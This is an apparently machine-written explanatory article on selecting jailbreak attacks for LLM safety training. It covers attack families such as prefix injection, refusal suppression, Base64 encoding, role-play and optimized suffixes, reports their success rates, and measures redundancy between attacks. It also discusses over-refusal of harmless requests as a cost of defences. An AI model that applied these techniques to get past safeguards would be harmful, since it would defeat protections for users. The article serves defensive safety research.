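# Redundancy and complementarity among jailbreak attacks in safety training

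## How jailbreak attacks become training material

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chatbot is a language model trained further to follow instructions. The model is trained on text about most subjects people write about, including forgery and weapons, so a chatbot trained only to follow instructions will help with those too. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Safety training is a form of fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples.

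A jailbreak attack words or alters a request so that a safety-trained model answers what it would otherwise refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early systematic account of these attacks. The attacker, who needs only a chat window, takes a request P that the model refuses and submits an altered version P′. The attack succeeds if the model responds to P′ with an on-topic answer to P. In tests on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both safety-trained models from spring 2023, such attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests. They succeeded on all 32 requests drawn from the developers' own red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses. Earlier safety work had targeted those 32 requests, so a refusal learned on the plain wording of a request evidently may not carry over to a disguised version.

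The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a standard test suite for attacks and defences, write it for a harmful behaviour y and N attacked requests x₁ to x_N as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. They count an evident attempt as a success even when, say, the malicious code contains errors, so ASR measures willingness more than danger. They also found that the length of answer under judgement could move the ASR by up to 30% under older scoring methods. Success rates from different papers are for that reason hard to compare.

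### The main attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that use the same technique. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten families.

| Attack family | Technique |
|---|---|
| Encoding | Writes the request in a code such as Base64, which the model can decode |
| Role-play | Puts the request inside a persona or a fictional scene |
| Prefix injection | Places instructions before the request that claim to override the safety rules |
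| Refusal suppression | Forbids the model to refuse, apologise or mention safety |
| Structured format | Asks for the answer as data fields, where a refusal in prose fits badly |
| Affirmative prefix | Starts the model's answer with a phrase of agreement |
| Past tense | Recasts the request as a question about history |
| Low-resource language | Translates the request into a language that is rare in training data |
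| Style transfer | Asks for the harmful content in a particular style or genre |
| Optimized suffix | Adds a string that a search algorithm has tuned to make the model comply |

Names are a poor guide to how many different attacks a list contains. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt introduced the term "prefix injection" for asking the model to begin its answer with a harmless-looking phrase. Zhou and colleagues list a very similar attack separately as the affirmative prefix. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 17 attacks into six families by how the attacker produces the prompt. It puts Base64 and translation into Zulu in the same family, obfuscation, while the table above separates them.

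The problem grows with the size of the collection. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, searched logs of real chatbot conversations and found 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics in 16,854 requests. After they merged tactics with nearly matching definitions, some of which had very different names, 5,688 remained. Because the merging was based on definitions, several of the remaining tactics, or several whole families, may still exploit the same failure mode, meaning the weakness in the model's safety behaviour that lets an attack through.

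### From an attack to a training set

Jiang and colleagues used these tactics to build WildJailbreak, a training dataset. They had GPT-4 write 50,050 direct harmful requests across 13 risk categories, and GPT-3.5 write a refusal to each. Two language models then rewrote the requests, applying two to seven randomly chosen tactics each time. Filters removed rewrites that were off topic or no longer harmful. The researchers paired each remaining rewrite with the refusal to the original request, which gave 82,728 training pairs.

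The other half of the dataset consists of 50,050 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and 78,706 harmless requests written like jailbreaks, all with helpful answers. For training, Jiang and colleagues combined 50,000 examples of each of the four types with 300,000 ordinary instructions and answers, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, on the mixture.

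The attack success rate on jailbreaks kept out of training was 71.0% for the model trained only on the ordinary examples and 1.7% for the model trained on the full mixture. The test jailbreaks came from the same generator as the training data, so this result is little evidence of how the model would handle new kinds of attack. Training on either half of the mixture alone worked less well. A model trained only on plain requests, both harmful and harmless, still complied with 57.5% of the jailbreaks. A model trained only on the jailbreak-style half resisted the jailbreaks but complied with 20.8% of direct harmful requests, compared with 3.1% for the full mixture.

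The harmless examples are needed to limit over-refusal, which ASR does not measure. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user asking how to "kill" a Python process, a routine programming question. When Jiang and colleagues left out the harmless examples, the ASR on their jailbreaks dropped further, to 0.2%, but the model refused 54.4% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 1.6% for the model trained on the full mixture.

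Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train a model on its own safe responses. The model's response to a plain request becomes the training target for the attacked version of that request. They keep only the pairs in which the model refuses the plain request but answers the attacked version. This left just 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model, but training on them cut the ASR of Gemini 2.5 Flash on one set of harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9%.

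The training also made the model less helpful. It answered 75.5% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, while a gentler variant of the method answered 88.3% but stopped far fewer attacks. The helpfulness test had fewer than 200 requests, so the exact gap is uncertain. Irpan and colleagues did not include harmless requests that look suspicious in the training data. They expect that adding them would restore much of the lost helpfulness, which fits what Jiang and colleagues saw.

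Because of its filter, this second recipe gets no training examples from an attack that never works on the model, whereas the WildJailbreak recipe keeps disguised requests whether or not they work on the model being trained.

### Two defences

Adversarial training, in the broad sense, is safety training on attacked versions of harmful requests, paired with safe responses. Both recipes above do this with a fixed dataset. Mazeika and colleagues instead update the attacks as the model changes. They keep a pool of 180 requests with optimized suffixes. At every step they draw eight, use the search algorithm to optimize their suffixes further against the current model, and then update the model to reduce the sum of three losses. In these losses, p(t | x) is the probability that the model assigns to a text t after the attacked request x.

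- The away loss, −log(1 − p(harmful target | x)), pushes the model off the harmful answer that the attack aims at. It is about 2.3 when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.1.
- The toward loss, −log p(refusal | x), pulls the model to a fixed refusal.
- The third is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a set of everyday conversations, and its job is to preserve ability.

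Each term penalizes failures that the others can miss. A model could lower the away loss by producing gibberish, which the toward loss penalizes. It could lower both losses by refusing every request, but this would raise its loss on the everyday conversations.

Optimized suffixes succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot. The model scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, while a comparable model without the defence scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues regard this as preserved performance, though half a point is a noticeable drop. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike the one used in training, such as those in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. They concluded that robust defence may need training on several diverse attacks. Some forms of adversarial training use no attack text.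 *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that disturb the model's internal numbers directly.

In in-context defence, the developer puts examples of refused requests in the prompt, before the user's message, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The defence relies on the model's tendency to continue a pattern. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with one or two examples, which were harmful requests with no attack applied. On the open chatbot Vicuna, suffixes tuned on other models succeeded 60% of the time without the defence, 12% with one example and 4% with two. Against PAIR, an attack that rewords the request over many rounds, two examples lowered the success rate only from 59% to 48%. When the attacker tuned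 the suffix against the defended prompt, the defence lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%.

The defence adds about 2% to the running time, and Wei, Wang and colleagues maintain that it does not make the model reject harmless prompts. They rely on two tests of general ability, which are weak evidence because they are not designed around harmless requests that look harmful. Results from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test of over-refusal, give reason to doubt the claim. One Mistral model fully refused only two of the test's safe prompts, but 9.6% of them with the developer's safety instructions in its prompt. This shows that text in the prompt can cause over-refusal without any retraining.

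Zhou and colleagues use both defences. They build the examples for the in-context defence from attacked requests, so the choice of attacks changes the defended system.

### Which attacks earn their place

A developer with dozens of known attacks has to decide which are worth including in the training set, because each one takes resources. An optimized suffix took Mazeika and colleagues 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and at that rate a thousand would occupy the processor for about two weeks. They used a shared pool to avoid this, but training still took 16 hours on eight processors. Encoding a request or wrapping it in a role-play template takes almost no compute, but the result still takes up room in a training set or a prompt and needs harmless counterparts to limit over-refusal.

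An attack's value for training depends on which other attacks are in the training set. If a burglar tries both the front and back doors of a house, locking only one achieves little because he can enter through the other. Locking both keeps him out, so the two locks are complementary. A second lock on the front door would be redundant, however good it is.

Zhou and colleagues call two attacks redundant as training material when they expose the same failure mode, so training on the second adds little safety after training on the first. Two attacks that are each of modest value alone can be complementary if they cover different weaknesses. An affirmative prefix and the original form of prefix injection both work by making the response open agreeably, so training on one may well protect against the other. Encoding hides the request itself, which seems to exploit a different weakness. Only testing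 the defended model can confirm these guesses.

Zhou and colleagues posed the question in this form in July 2026. Earlier work had mostly ranked attacks by how often they succeed. For example, Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions, and reported an attack success rate (ASR) for each pairing of attack and model that could be run. An automated search that starts from a ready-made jailbreak had the highest average ASR, at 0.87, while Base64 averaged 0.16. This ranking has limited use for a defender. Base64 succeeded 2% of the time on one small open model and 49% of the time on GPT-4, so its rank depends on the model under attack. A single off-the-shelf filter also reduced the top attack's ASR to zero, which led Chu and colleagues to advise researchers to give that whole family of attacks lower priority.

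An attack's success rate also doesn't show how much its successes repeat one another. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 94.3% of requests and the method of Jiang and colleagues on 93.1%. When Jiang and colleagues then asked for up to five differently worded successes per request within thirty tries, the average rates were 59.5% for PAIR and 88.1% for their own method. Attacks that differ in wording don't necessarily differ in their value for training. Zhou and colleagues measured that value directly by defending a model with one attack family at a time, and found that it matched the ranking by success rate only weakly.

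## Defining what one more attack adds

Because an attack's training value depends on which other attacks are used with it, Zhou and colleagues assign values to sets of attacks. They write v(S) for the measured safety of a system after a developer has defended it using the set of attacks S. For each value, the developer generates examples from the attacks in S, applies the defence, and tests the result on attacked requests not used to build it. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

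The marginal value of an attack a, given a set S that doesn't yet contain it, is

v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S),

where S ∪ {a} means S with a added. The attack is redundant, given S, if this difference is close to zero. Two versions of the difference are cheap to obtain. The gain alone, v({a}) − v(∅), compares a defence built only on a with no defence at all (∅ is the empty set). The loss from the full set compares a defence built on every available attack with one that leaves out a. With ten attack families, either measure takes eleven values of v. The complete function has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values, each of which needs its own defended system.

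The marginal value of an attack can be negative. When Zhou and colleagues put examples of two attacks in the prompt of Ministral-3-8B, a small open model, v was 0.645. Adding two more attacks lowered it to 0.562. Their random sets showed the same tendency, with five pairs averaging 0.618 and five sets of four averaging 0.534. These are few sets on one model, but they are enough to show that a surplus attack can do harm as well as waste money.

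### A worked example

Suppose a developer has three attacks, A, B and C, and has measured v for all eight possible sets. The numbers here are invented.

| Attacks in the set | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Attack B alone gives a gain of 0.38, close to A's 0.40, but after A it adds only 0.42 − 0.40 = 0.02. C alone gives a gain of only 0.15, but after A it adds 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. A developer who has room for two attacks and picks the two with the highest individual gains would choose A and B, for a combined gain of 0.42, even though A and C together give 0.60.

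Judging each attack by how much the total drops when it is removed from the full set can also mislead, in a different way. Removing A lowers the total by 0.04 and removing B lowers it by 0.02, so both look dispensable, but removing both lowers it by 0.62 − 0.15 = 0.47, about three quarters. Each is redundant only while the other stays in the set. Their credit also depends on the order in which the developer adds them, since the first one added gets nearly all of it. Shapley scores account for this by averaging over all orders.

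The interaction between two attacks puts a number on the overlap:

v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅).

The last term adds back the baseline of the undefended system, which is subtracted once too often because both single values contain it. For A and B, the interaction is 0.42 − 0.40 − 0.38 + 0 = −0.36, which means they overlap. For A and C, it is 0.60 − 0.40 − 0.15 + 0 = +0.05, a small synergy. The interaction for A and B also equals B's marginal value after A minus its gain alone, or 0.02 − 0.38 = −0.36.

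*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), a paper on explaining the predictions of models, points out that two items can simply add up in isolation and still interact once a third is present. The general formula therefore measures the interaction on top of a set S:

v(S ∪ {a, b}) − v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S ∪ {b}) + v(S).

With C already in the set, the interaction between A and B is 0.62 − 0.60 − 0.58 + 0.15 = −0.41, a slightly larger overlap than before. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives a standard index that averages the interaction over every possible set of other attacks. The example has only two such sets, the empty set and C alone, and weighting them equally gives an average of −0.385.

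Two attacks can be related even when their interaction is near zero. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) interprets the interaction as synergy minus redundancy, so the two can cancel. In a test of 100 requests, for example, training on either attack alone might fix the same ten, while training on both fixes those ten plus another ten. The interaction is then 0.20 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0, although the attacks are redundant on the first ten requests and synergistic on the other ten. A developer who records the result for each request can see both effects.

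### Diminishing and increasing returns

A function v is submodular if, for any set S contained in a larger set T and any attack a outside T,

v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {a}) − v(T).

Under a submodular function, an attack never adds more to a large collection than to a smaller one inside it, so returns diminish. Under a supermodular function, it never adds less, so returns increase. Under a modular function, each attack adds the same amount to any collection it joins.

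Bilmes (2022), in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the terms with drinks. Coffee and tea both wake a person up, so having one lowers the value of the other. Milk and coffee are worth more together than apart. Milk and lemon don't affect each other's value unless there is tea. They then become substitutes, because people generally don't want both in the same cup. One function can therefore contain substitutes, complements and items that don't affect each other's value. The invented example above is also mixed, since B loses value after A while C gains some.

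Diminishing returns are natural in jailbreak training when each attack covers certain failure modes and covering a mode once is enough. Bilmes calls this a set cover function, whose value is the number of things covered, so covering one of them again adds nothing. Increasing returns arise when a request stays unsafe until the developer has closed several weaknesses. How often this happens depends partly on how the developer scores the tests.

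### Average or worst case

Suppose a developer tests a system with N harmful requests and T attacks, and lets cᵢₜ be 1 if attack t obtains a harmful answer to request i and 0 if it doesn't. There are two obvious ways to summarize the results:

average success rate = (1/NT) Σᵢ Σₜ cᵢₜ

worst-case success rate = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₜ cᵢₜ

The maximum is 1 if any attack succeeds on the request, so the worst-case rate is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. *MixAT* (2025), which introduces an adversarial training method, calls this the "At Least One" attack success rate (ALO-ASR).

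The idea comes from earlier work on image classifiers. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) describes an extreme case in which each of n attacks fools the classifier on a different one of n images. Each attack has a success rate of only 1/n, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each image always succeeds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends scoring each example against all attacks, though it adds that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the true worst case.

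With jailbreaks, the success rate of a single attack seems to be a worse guide to that of the whole suite. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) covers encoded attacks on models that process both images and text. With only a guard model as protection, the strongest attack succeeded on 53% to 73% of the requests that the whole suite succeeded on. Under one of the defences tested on the model Qwen2.5-VL, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time on average, yet at least one attack succeeded on 68% of requests.

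If v is one minus the average attack success rate, training that stops half of the test attacks gets half the credit. If v is one minus the worst-case rate, a request counts as safe only when every test attack fails on it. Training on two attacks can then raise v a great deal even if training on either one alone adds nothing, because each protects against different test attacks.

*Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, a paper by Krause, McMahan and colleagues on problems such as where to place sensors, shows that the minimum of several submodular functions need not be submodular. In their example, one item scores 1 on the first of two tests and 0 on the second, another item does the reverse, and the overall score is the lower of the two results. Each item alone has an overall score of 0 and the pair scores 1, so the interaction is +1. Two other items score slightly above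 0 on both tests. Choosing two items by always adding the one with the largest immediate gain selects these and gives an overall score close to 0. Screening attacks one at a time against a worst-case score can miss a useful pair in the same way.

Results in *MixAT* show this kind of synergy in a real model, the open chatbot Zephyr-7B. The tests used 40 harmful requests, both plain and under six attacks. Without a defence, the worst-case rate was 100%. It fell to 77.5% after training on persuasive rewordings alone, and to 67.5% after training only on small disturbances of the model's internal representation of the text. Training on both reduced it to 22.5%. With v as one minus the worst-case rate, the interaction is 0.775 − 0.225 − 0.325 + 0 = +0.225. If v is based on the average rate over the same tests instead, the pair looks redundant. The training runs differed in length, so the size of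 the effect is approximate.

A worst-case rate also depends on how hard the testers try. Adding attacks to the suite can raise it but not lower it, and it rises with repeated attempts. *MixAT* reports that when ten answers were sampled for each request, raising the randomness of the model's output barely changed the average success rate but increased the chance of at least one harmful answer. Comparing v for two training sets therefore requires the same test suite and the same number of attempts.

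Tests on the undefended model can show that attacks complement each other for an attacker, but not whether a defender needs to train on all of them. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) defines Union Coverage as the share of requests broken by at least one variant of an attack, and treats variants as complementary if this share is far above the success rate of the best single variant. Variants that break different requests may still exploit one weakness, in which case training on a single variant could stop them all. And two attacks that break exactly the same requests may exploit different weaknesses and both belong in the training set.

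### How much over-refusal counts

A score that ignores over-refusal gives top marks to a model that refuses everything. For their tests of attack sets on Ministral-3-8B, Zhou and colleagues used

v = 0.8 × (safety score) + 0.2 × (1 − over-refusal rate).

The safety score is the relative reduction in attack success compared with the undefended model, so the undefended model gets 0 for safety. Its v is still 0.196, because it refuses only 2% of the harmless test requests and 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196. Gains over 0.196 are therefore a better way to compare attacks in this setting than v itself. Over-refusal alone would have had to rise by about 42 percentage points to cause the drop in v from 0.645 to 0.562 after two extra attacks, so resistance to attacks probably fell too.

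The weights 0.8 and 0.2 are a judgement about what matters, and they can decide whether an attack is worth adding. *MixAT* tested adding optimized suffixes to its standard training mixture, where they made up a tenth of the examples. The table below applies two sets of weights to the results. The safety score is one minus the worst-case rate, and the other term is the share of harmless XSTest requests answered. Both "change in v" columns are calculated from the published rates.

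| Model | Worst-case rate, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after | Change in v, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Change in v, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 15.0% → 7.5% | 74.0% → 56.4% | +0.025 | −0.051 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.0% → 15.0% | 40.0% → 47.6% | +0.095 | +0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.0% → 5.0% | 40.4% → 46.8% | +0.093 | +0.082 |

On Zephyr-7B, the suffixes are worth adding only if over-refusal has a weight below about 0.30. On the other two models they improve both terms, so they are worth adding whatever the weights. The Zephyr result is fragile because the fall of 7.5 points represents only three of the 40 test requests. The text of *MixAT* also gives the rate before the addition as 12.5%, one request lower than in its table. Starting from 12.5%, the gain with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 shrinks from 0.025 to 0.005, and a developer would call the suffixes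 redundant.

### Which attacks are tested, and who judges

A test suite can only show whether training stops the attacks it contains. If the suite contains no encoded requests, training on encoding will look useless even if it fixes a serious weakness. If half the suite consists of role-play, training on an attack that improves resistance to role-play will look more useful than it would on a balanced suite.

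*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) shows that the ranking of two safeguards can reverse when the attack changes. Attacks based on a genetic search succeeded 3% of the time against a guard model and 75% of the time against a prompt that primes the protected model to refuse. Attacks driven by a language model succeeded 19% of the time against the guard and 7% against the prompt. The genetic search had far more tries, a median of 720 per request compared with 24, which may explain much of its success against the prompt but can't explain why the guard did worse against the language-model attacks.

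The judge that decides whether an answer is harmful is also part of v. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. Attacks in low-resource languages had an average success rate of 96.0% when judged by a keyword search and 2.7% when judged by a language model following a detailed scoring guide. Keyword judges usually look for stock phrases of refusal, so they may well count a refusal in Zulu, or a garbled answer, as a success. The keyword judge would make it seem that training on such attacks could prevent many harmful answers, but under the language model judge, their marginal value on tests of the same kind could not exceed a few hundredths.

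### Why redundancy belongs to a setting

Zhou and colleagues add a subscript to v for the setting, which can include the model, the defence, the tests, the computing budget and the scoring rule. A finding that an attack is redundant applies only to one setting and one set of attacks already in use. In the Zephyr and Llama results above, the same addition had different value on different models. This may be partly because models start with different weaknesses. Irpan and colleagues got more or fewer usable training examples from the same kinds of jailbreak, depending on how readily the initial model refused.

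The training procedure affects the result even when the types of attack stay the same. The standard *MixAT* recipe generates its attacks during training, against the current model. When the researchers instead generated them all in advance on the original model, the worst-case rate doubled from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and slightly more than doubled, to 52.5%, on Llama3-8B. A developer who measured an attack's value with the weaker procedure could easily underrate it.

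Some defences don't use attacks, such as a fixed reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly, so v(S) is the same for every S and every attack has a marginal value of zero. Zhou and colleagues regard attack selection as ill-posed in such cases. The zeros carry no information about the attacks, any of which could be valuable under a different defence.

### The ceiling effect

Because v can't exceed 1, the most that another attack can add shrinks as v rises. If the attacks in use have brought v to 0.95, any further attack can add at most 0.05, so it looks redundant whatever weakness it exposes.

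Some of Zhou and colleagues' results are close to this limit. When they defended Llama-3-8B with examples of one family at a time, refusal suppression ranked first at 0.904 and optimized suffixes ranked seventh at 0.846. After any of the top seven families, a second can add at most 0.154. If the undefended model counts as 0, the interaction between any two of the seven is −0.69 or lower. The seven include role-play and optimized suffixes, which have little in common as techniques, so an overlap of this size is not evidence of a shared failure mode.

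The effect begins well below the ceiling. Suppose training on one attack stops a share p of the attacked test requests, training on another stops a share q, and the two work independently. This is a case of what Bilmes calls probabilistic coverage. Together they stop

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq,

so the interaction is −pq, which is negative although neither attack duplicates the other. If p and q are both 0.9, the pair reaches 0.99 and the second attack adds 0.09, a tenth of its gain alone. If both are 0.1, the pair reaches 0.19 and the second attack again adds 0.09, but this time that is nine tenths of its gain alone.

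One remedy is to measure the share of remaining failures that an attack removes. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes 90% of the remaining failures, the same proportion that the second attack removes when it comes first. A redundant attack would leave v at 0.90 and remove none. To apply this measure, the developer replaces v with −ln(1 − v), a scale on which independent attacks add up. In the example, each attack scores 2.30 and the pair scores 4.61 (after rounding), so the interaction is zero. By this measure, the suffixes that added only 0.075 to the worst-case score of Zephyr-7B had a substantial effect, since they halved the remaining failures. But they reduced those failures only from six requests to three, and all such ratios depend on a handful of cases when the score is near its maximum.

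The other remedy is a harder test, such as the worst-case rate, which counts a request as a failure if at least one attack succeeds on it. In the Qwen2.5-VL example, the average success rate of 10.8% can fall by at most 10.8 percentage points, while the worst-case rate on the same requests can fall by 68. *Blind, Not Weak* also found that the worst-case rate was 3.3 times the average without a defence and 6.8 times the average with the strongest combination of defences. The average can therefore get close to zero while many requests are still open to at least one attack, and a developer who relies on it may stop adding attacks too early.

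## Sorting candidate attacks by failure mode before training

To measure every pairwise interaction among ten attack families, a developer needs 56 values of v: one for the undefended system, ten for single families and 45 for pairs. For a hundred families, the developer would need 5,051. Few developers could build that many defended systems, so they look for signs of redundancy in the undefended model. They can sort attacks by the weakness each one seems to exploit, compare the requests each one succeeds on, or compare what happens inside the model during each attack. These screens need no safety training, but they don't measure v.

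### Sorting by cause

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two broad failure modes, the first of which they call competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attack can make these aims conflict. Prefix injection tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. Refusal suppression tells the model not to use the usual words of refusal, which makes it more likely to start answering and then to continue.

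Mismatched generalization occurs when a model has an ability in a domain where it never learned to refuse, because its general training includes far more kinds of text than its safety training. For example, large models learn Base64 from their general training data, but safety training probably contains few requests written in it. Wei and colleagues give the same explanation for attacks that ask for an unusual output format, bury the request among unrelated ones, or ask for an article in the style of a particular website.

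The two causes suggest different training remedies. The obvious fix for a gap in coverage is to add examples from the missing domain, although other uncovered domains remain vulnerable. Competing objectives are built into the way developers train chatbots, and Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't remove the conflict. They suggest that a full solution may require including human values in general training. Attacks that exploit this conflict may still be well worth training on, since the argument is only about a full solution.

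Some evidence for the two causes comes from changing one part of an attack at a time. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening in prefix injection with "Hello!", its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. Reversing the rules in refusal suppression lowered its rate from 25% to zero. Encoding only the request in Base64 worked 9% of the time, asking only for a Base64 answer worked 6%, and doing both worked 34%. Wei and colleagues think the encoded answer helps because whether the model refuses depends partly on how its answer begins, which prefix injection also exploits. So even the standard example of mismatched generalization seems to work partly through the other cause. The researchers had no access to the models' weights or training data, and they call their confirmation of the two causes indirect.

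The table gives some of their success rates on the 32 red-teaming requests.

| Attack | Cause | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| Ban on long words | Competing objectives | 22% | 25% |
| Base64 | Mismatched generalization | 34% | 38% |
| Unrelated extra requests | Mismatched generalization | 44% | 47% |
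| Encyclopedia article | Mismatched generalization | 38% | 0% |
| Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 together | Both | 56% | 66% |
| The same with style, website and format demands | Both | 94% | 81% |

Some attacks that exploit each failure mode never worked on Claude, while others that exploit the same one did. A shared failure mode is therefore weak evidence that training on one attack would make another redundant. There is evidence that Anthropic, Claude's developer, had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it. Wei and colleagues class these attacks mainly under competing objectives, yet two other attacks of that kind, refusal suppression and the ban on long words, still worked. Claude also refused a harmless request put in the same role-play wording, so it may have learned to recognize the wording rather than the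 underlying trick.

### Why combined attacks are hard to sort

Combinations of simple attacks did much better than the individual attacks, and Wei and colleagues suspect that they may be the hardest attacks to defend against. The published rates show that on Claude, one combination succeeded on requests where each of its component attacks failed. Prefix injection succeeded on none of the 32 requests, refusal suppression on five and Base64 on twelve, so together they succeeded on at most 17. Their combination succeeded on 21, including at least four on which all three had failed separately. The GPT-4 figures don't support this conclusion, because the separate attacks could have succeeded on up to 26 requests and the combination succeeded on 18.

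If a combined attack needs both of its ingredients to work, closing the weakness that either one exploits stops the attack, and training on the other adds nothing for that request. If either ingredient is enough by itself, training has to close both weaknesses. The four Claude requests look like the first case, although training rarely closes a weakness completely. A developer can't tell which case applies from a label such as "both causes".

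*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the two causes and adds two more groups, adversarial robustness and mixed attacks. The mixed group includes any attack that uses techniques from at least two of the other groups. This avoids forcing a combined attack into one of those groups, but two mixed attacks may share no techniques, so a developer can't assume that one can substitute for the other.

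### Sorting by technique

Chu and colleagues sort attacks by how the attacker produces the prompt, which is easier to observe than why the attack works. Their obfuscation family includes both plain Base64 and a combination of Base64, prefix injection and style demands. A developer who trained on one attack per family might choose plain Base64 and leave out the combination, which had a success rate of 0.74 on GPT-4, compared with 0.49 for plain Base64.

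Their results also vary within the family. On Vicuna, Base64, translation into Zulu and the combination all had success rates between 0.13 and 0.18, while DrAttack, which is in the same family but uses harmless-looking synonyms, had a rate of 0.85. Vicuna is a small model that may not understand Base64 or Zulu well, but it has no trouble with English synonyms. Sorting attacks by family alone misses this difference in what they require of the model.

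Attacks in different families can also be closely related. Several automated methods start from jailbreaks that people wrote and shared online, and Chu and colleagues report that the results follow similar trends. But on Llama 3, the three human-written jailbreaks succeeded at most 2% of the time, while three automated searches that start from such material reached 31%, 52% and 88%. An attack's origin is therefore a reason to test it against related attacks, but little evidence that they will perform alike.

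Many taxonomies sort attacks by several principles at once. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection (attacks that slip instructions into a model's input), examines a scheme by Xu and colleagues with seven types of jailbreak. Two of the types are defined by how the attacker searched for the prompt. Another is defined by weaknesses of the model and includes ciphers, foreign languages and pictures made of text characters. A "strategy-based" type includes persuasion, role-play, requests written as code and requests split into fragments, which *SoK* assigns to several kinds of construction. The number of these seven types in a training set would therefore be a poor measure of how many weaknesses the set covers.

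*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) separates some of these principles. It sorts attacks from a red-teaming challenge into seven families by mechanism, and classes prompts that rely mainly on ready-made optimized triggers separately as automatic attacks. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51% of the dialogues. Success rates across the seven families ranged from 9.4%, for encoding, to 17.2%. A collection that mirrors what attackers try most often would therefore be about half role-play, regardless of how useful role-play is for training.

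A taxonomy is more useful for ensuring that a test is broad. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) chose twelve known attacks to cover a taxonomy of attack mechanisms, and reported results for eleven of them on eight open models. The models gave unsafe answers 11.08% of the time to plain requests and 18.65% of the time under attack. On three of the larger models, however, the attacks produced fewer unsafe answers than the plain requests. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons, including real robustness, misunderstanding of the altered prompts and errors by the automated judges. The models may also have refused because they recognized the form of a jailbreak.

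That last possibility affects which way of sorting is likely to predict training value. If safety training mostly teaches a model to recognize forms, attacks that look alike will tend to be redundant, but if it teaches the model to recognize a harmful request under any disguise, attacks that look nothing alike may be redundant too. What the model learns depends on the training method and data, which a taxonomy of attacks leaves out.

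### Overlap in the requests that each attack breaks

A developer can avoid labels by running every attack on the same requests and comparing the successes. Let A be the set of requests that one attack breaks and B the set that another breaks. Their Jaccard overlap is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of requests that both attacks break, divided by the number that at least one of them breaks. It is 0 if the attacks have no successes in common and 1 if they break exactly the same requests.

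Suppose a developer tests three attacks on 20 requests. Attack A succeeds on 12 and attack B on 10, with nine in common. Together they succeed on 13, so their overlap is 9/13, or 0.69. Attack C succeeds on only four, all among A's 12. The overlap between A and C is 4/12, or 0.33, which makes C look fairly distinct even though it adds no new successes. Dividing the shared successes by the size of the smaller set corrects this, giving 0.9 for A and B and 1.0 for A and C.

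Jaccard overlap also rises with the success rates themselves. If two attacks each break a share p of the requests and their successes are unrelated, the expected overlap in a large test is about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

The overlap expected by chance is 0.05 when p is 0.1 and 0.82 when p is 0.9, so two strong attacks will look redundant whatever they exploit, and two weak ones will look distinct. A developer should compare the number of shared successes with the number expected by chance. For A and B in the example, chance would give 12 × 10 / 20 = 6 shared requests, but the test found nine, so these attacks seem to favour the same requests.

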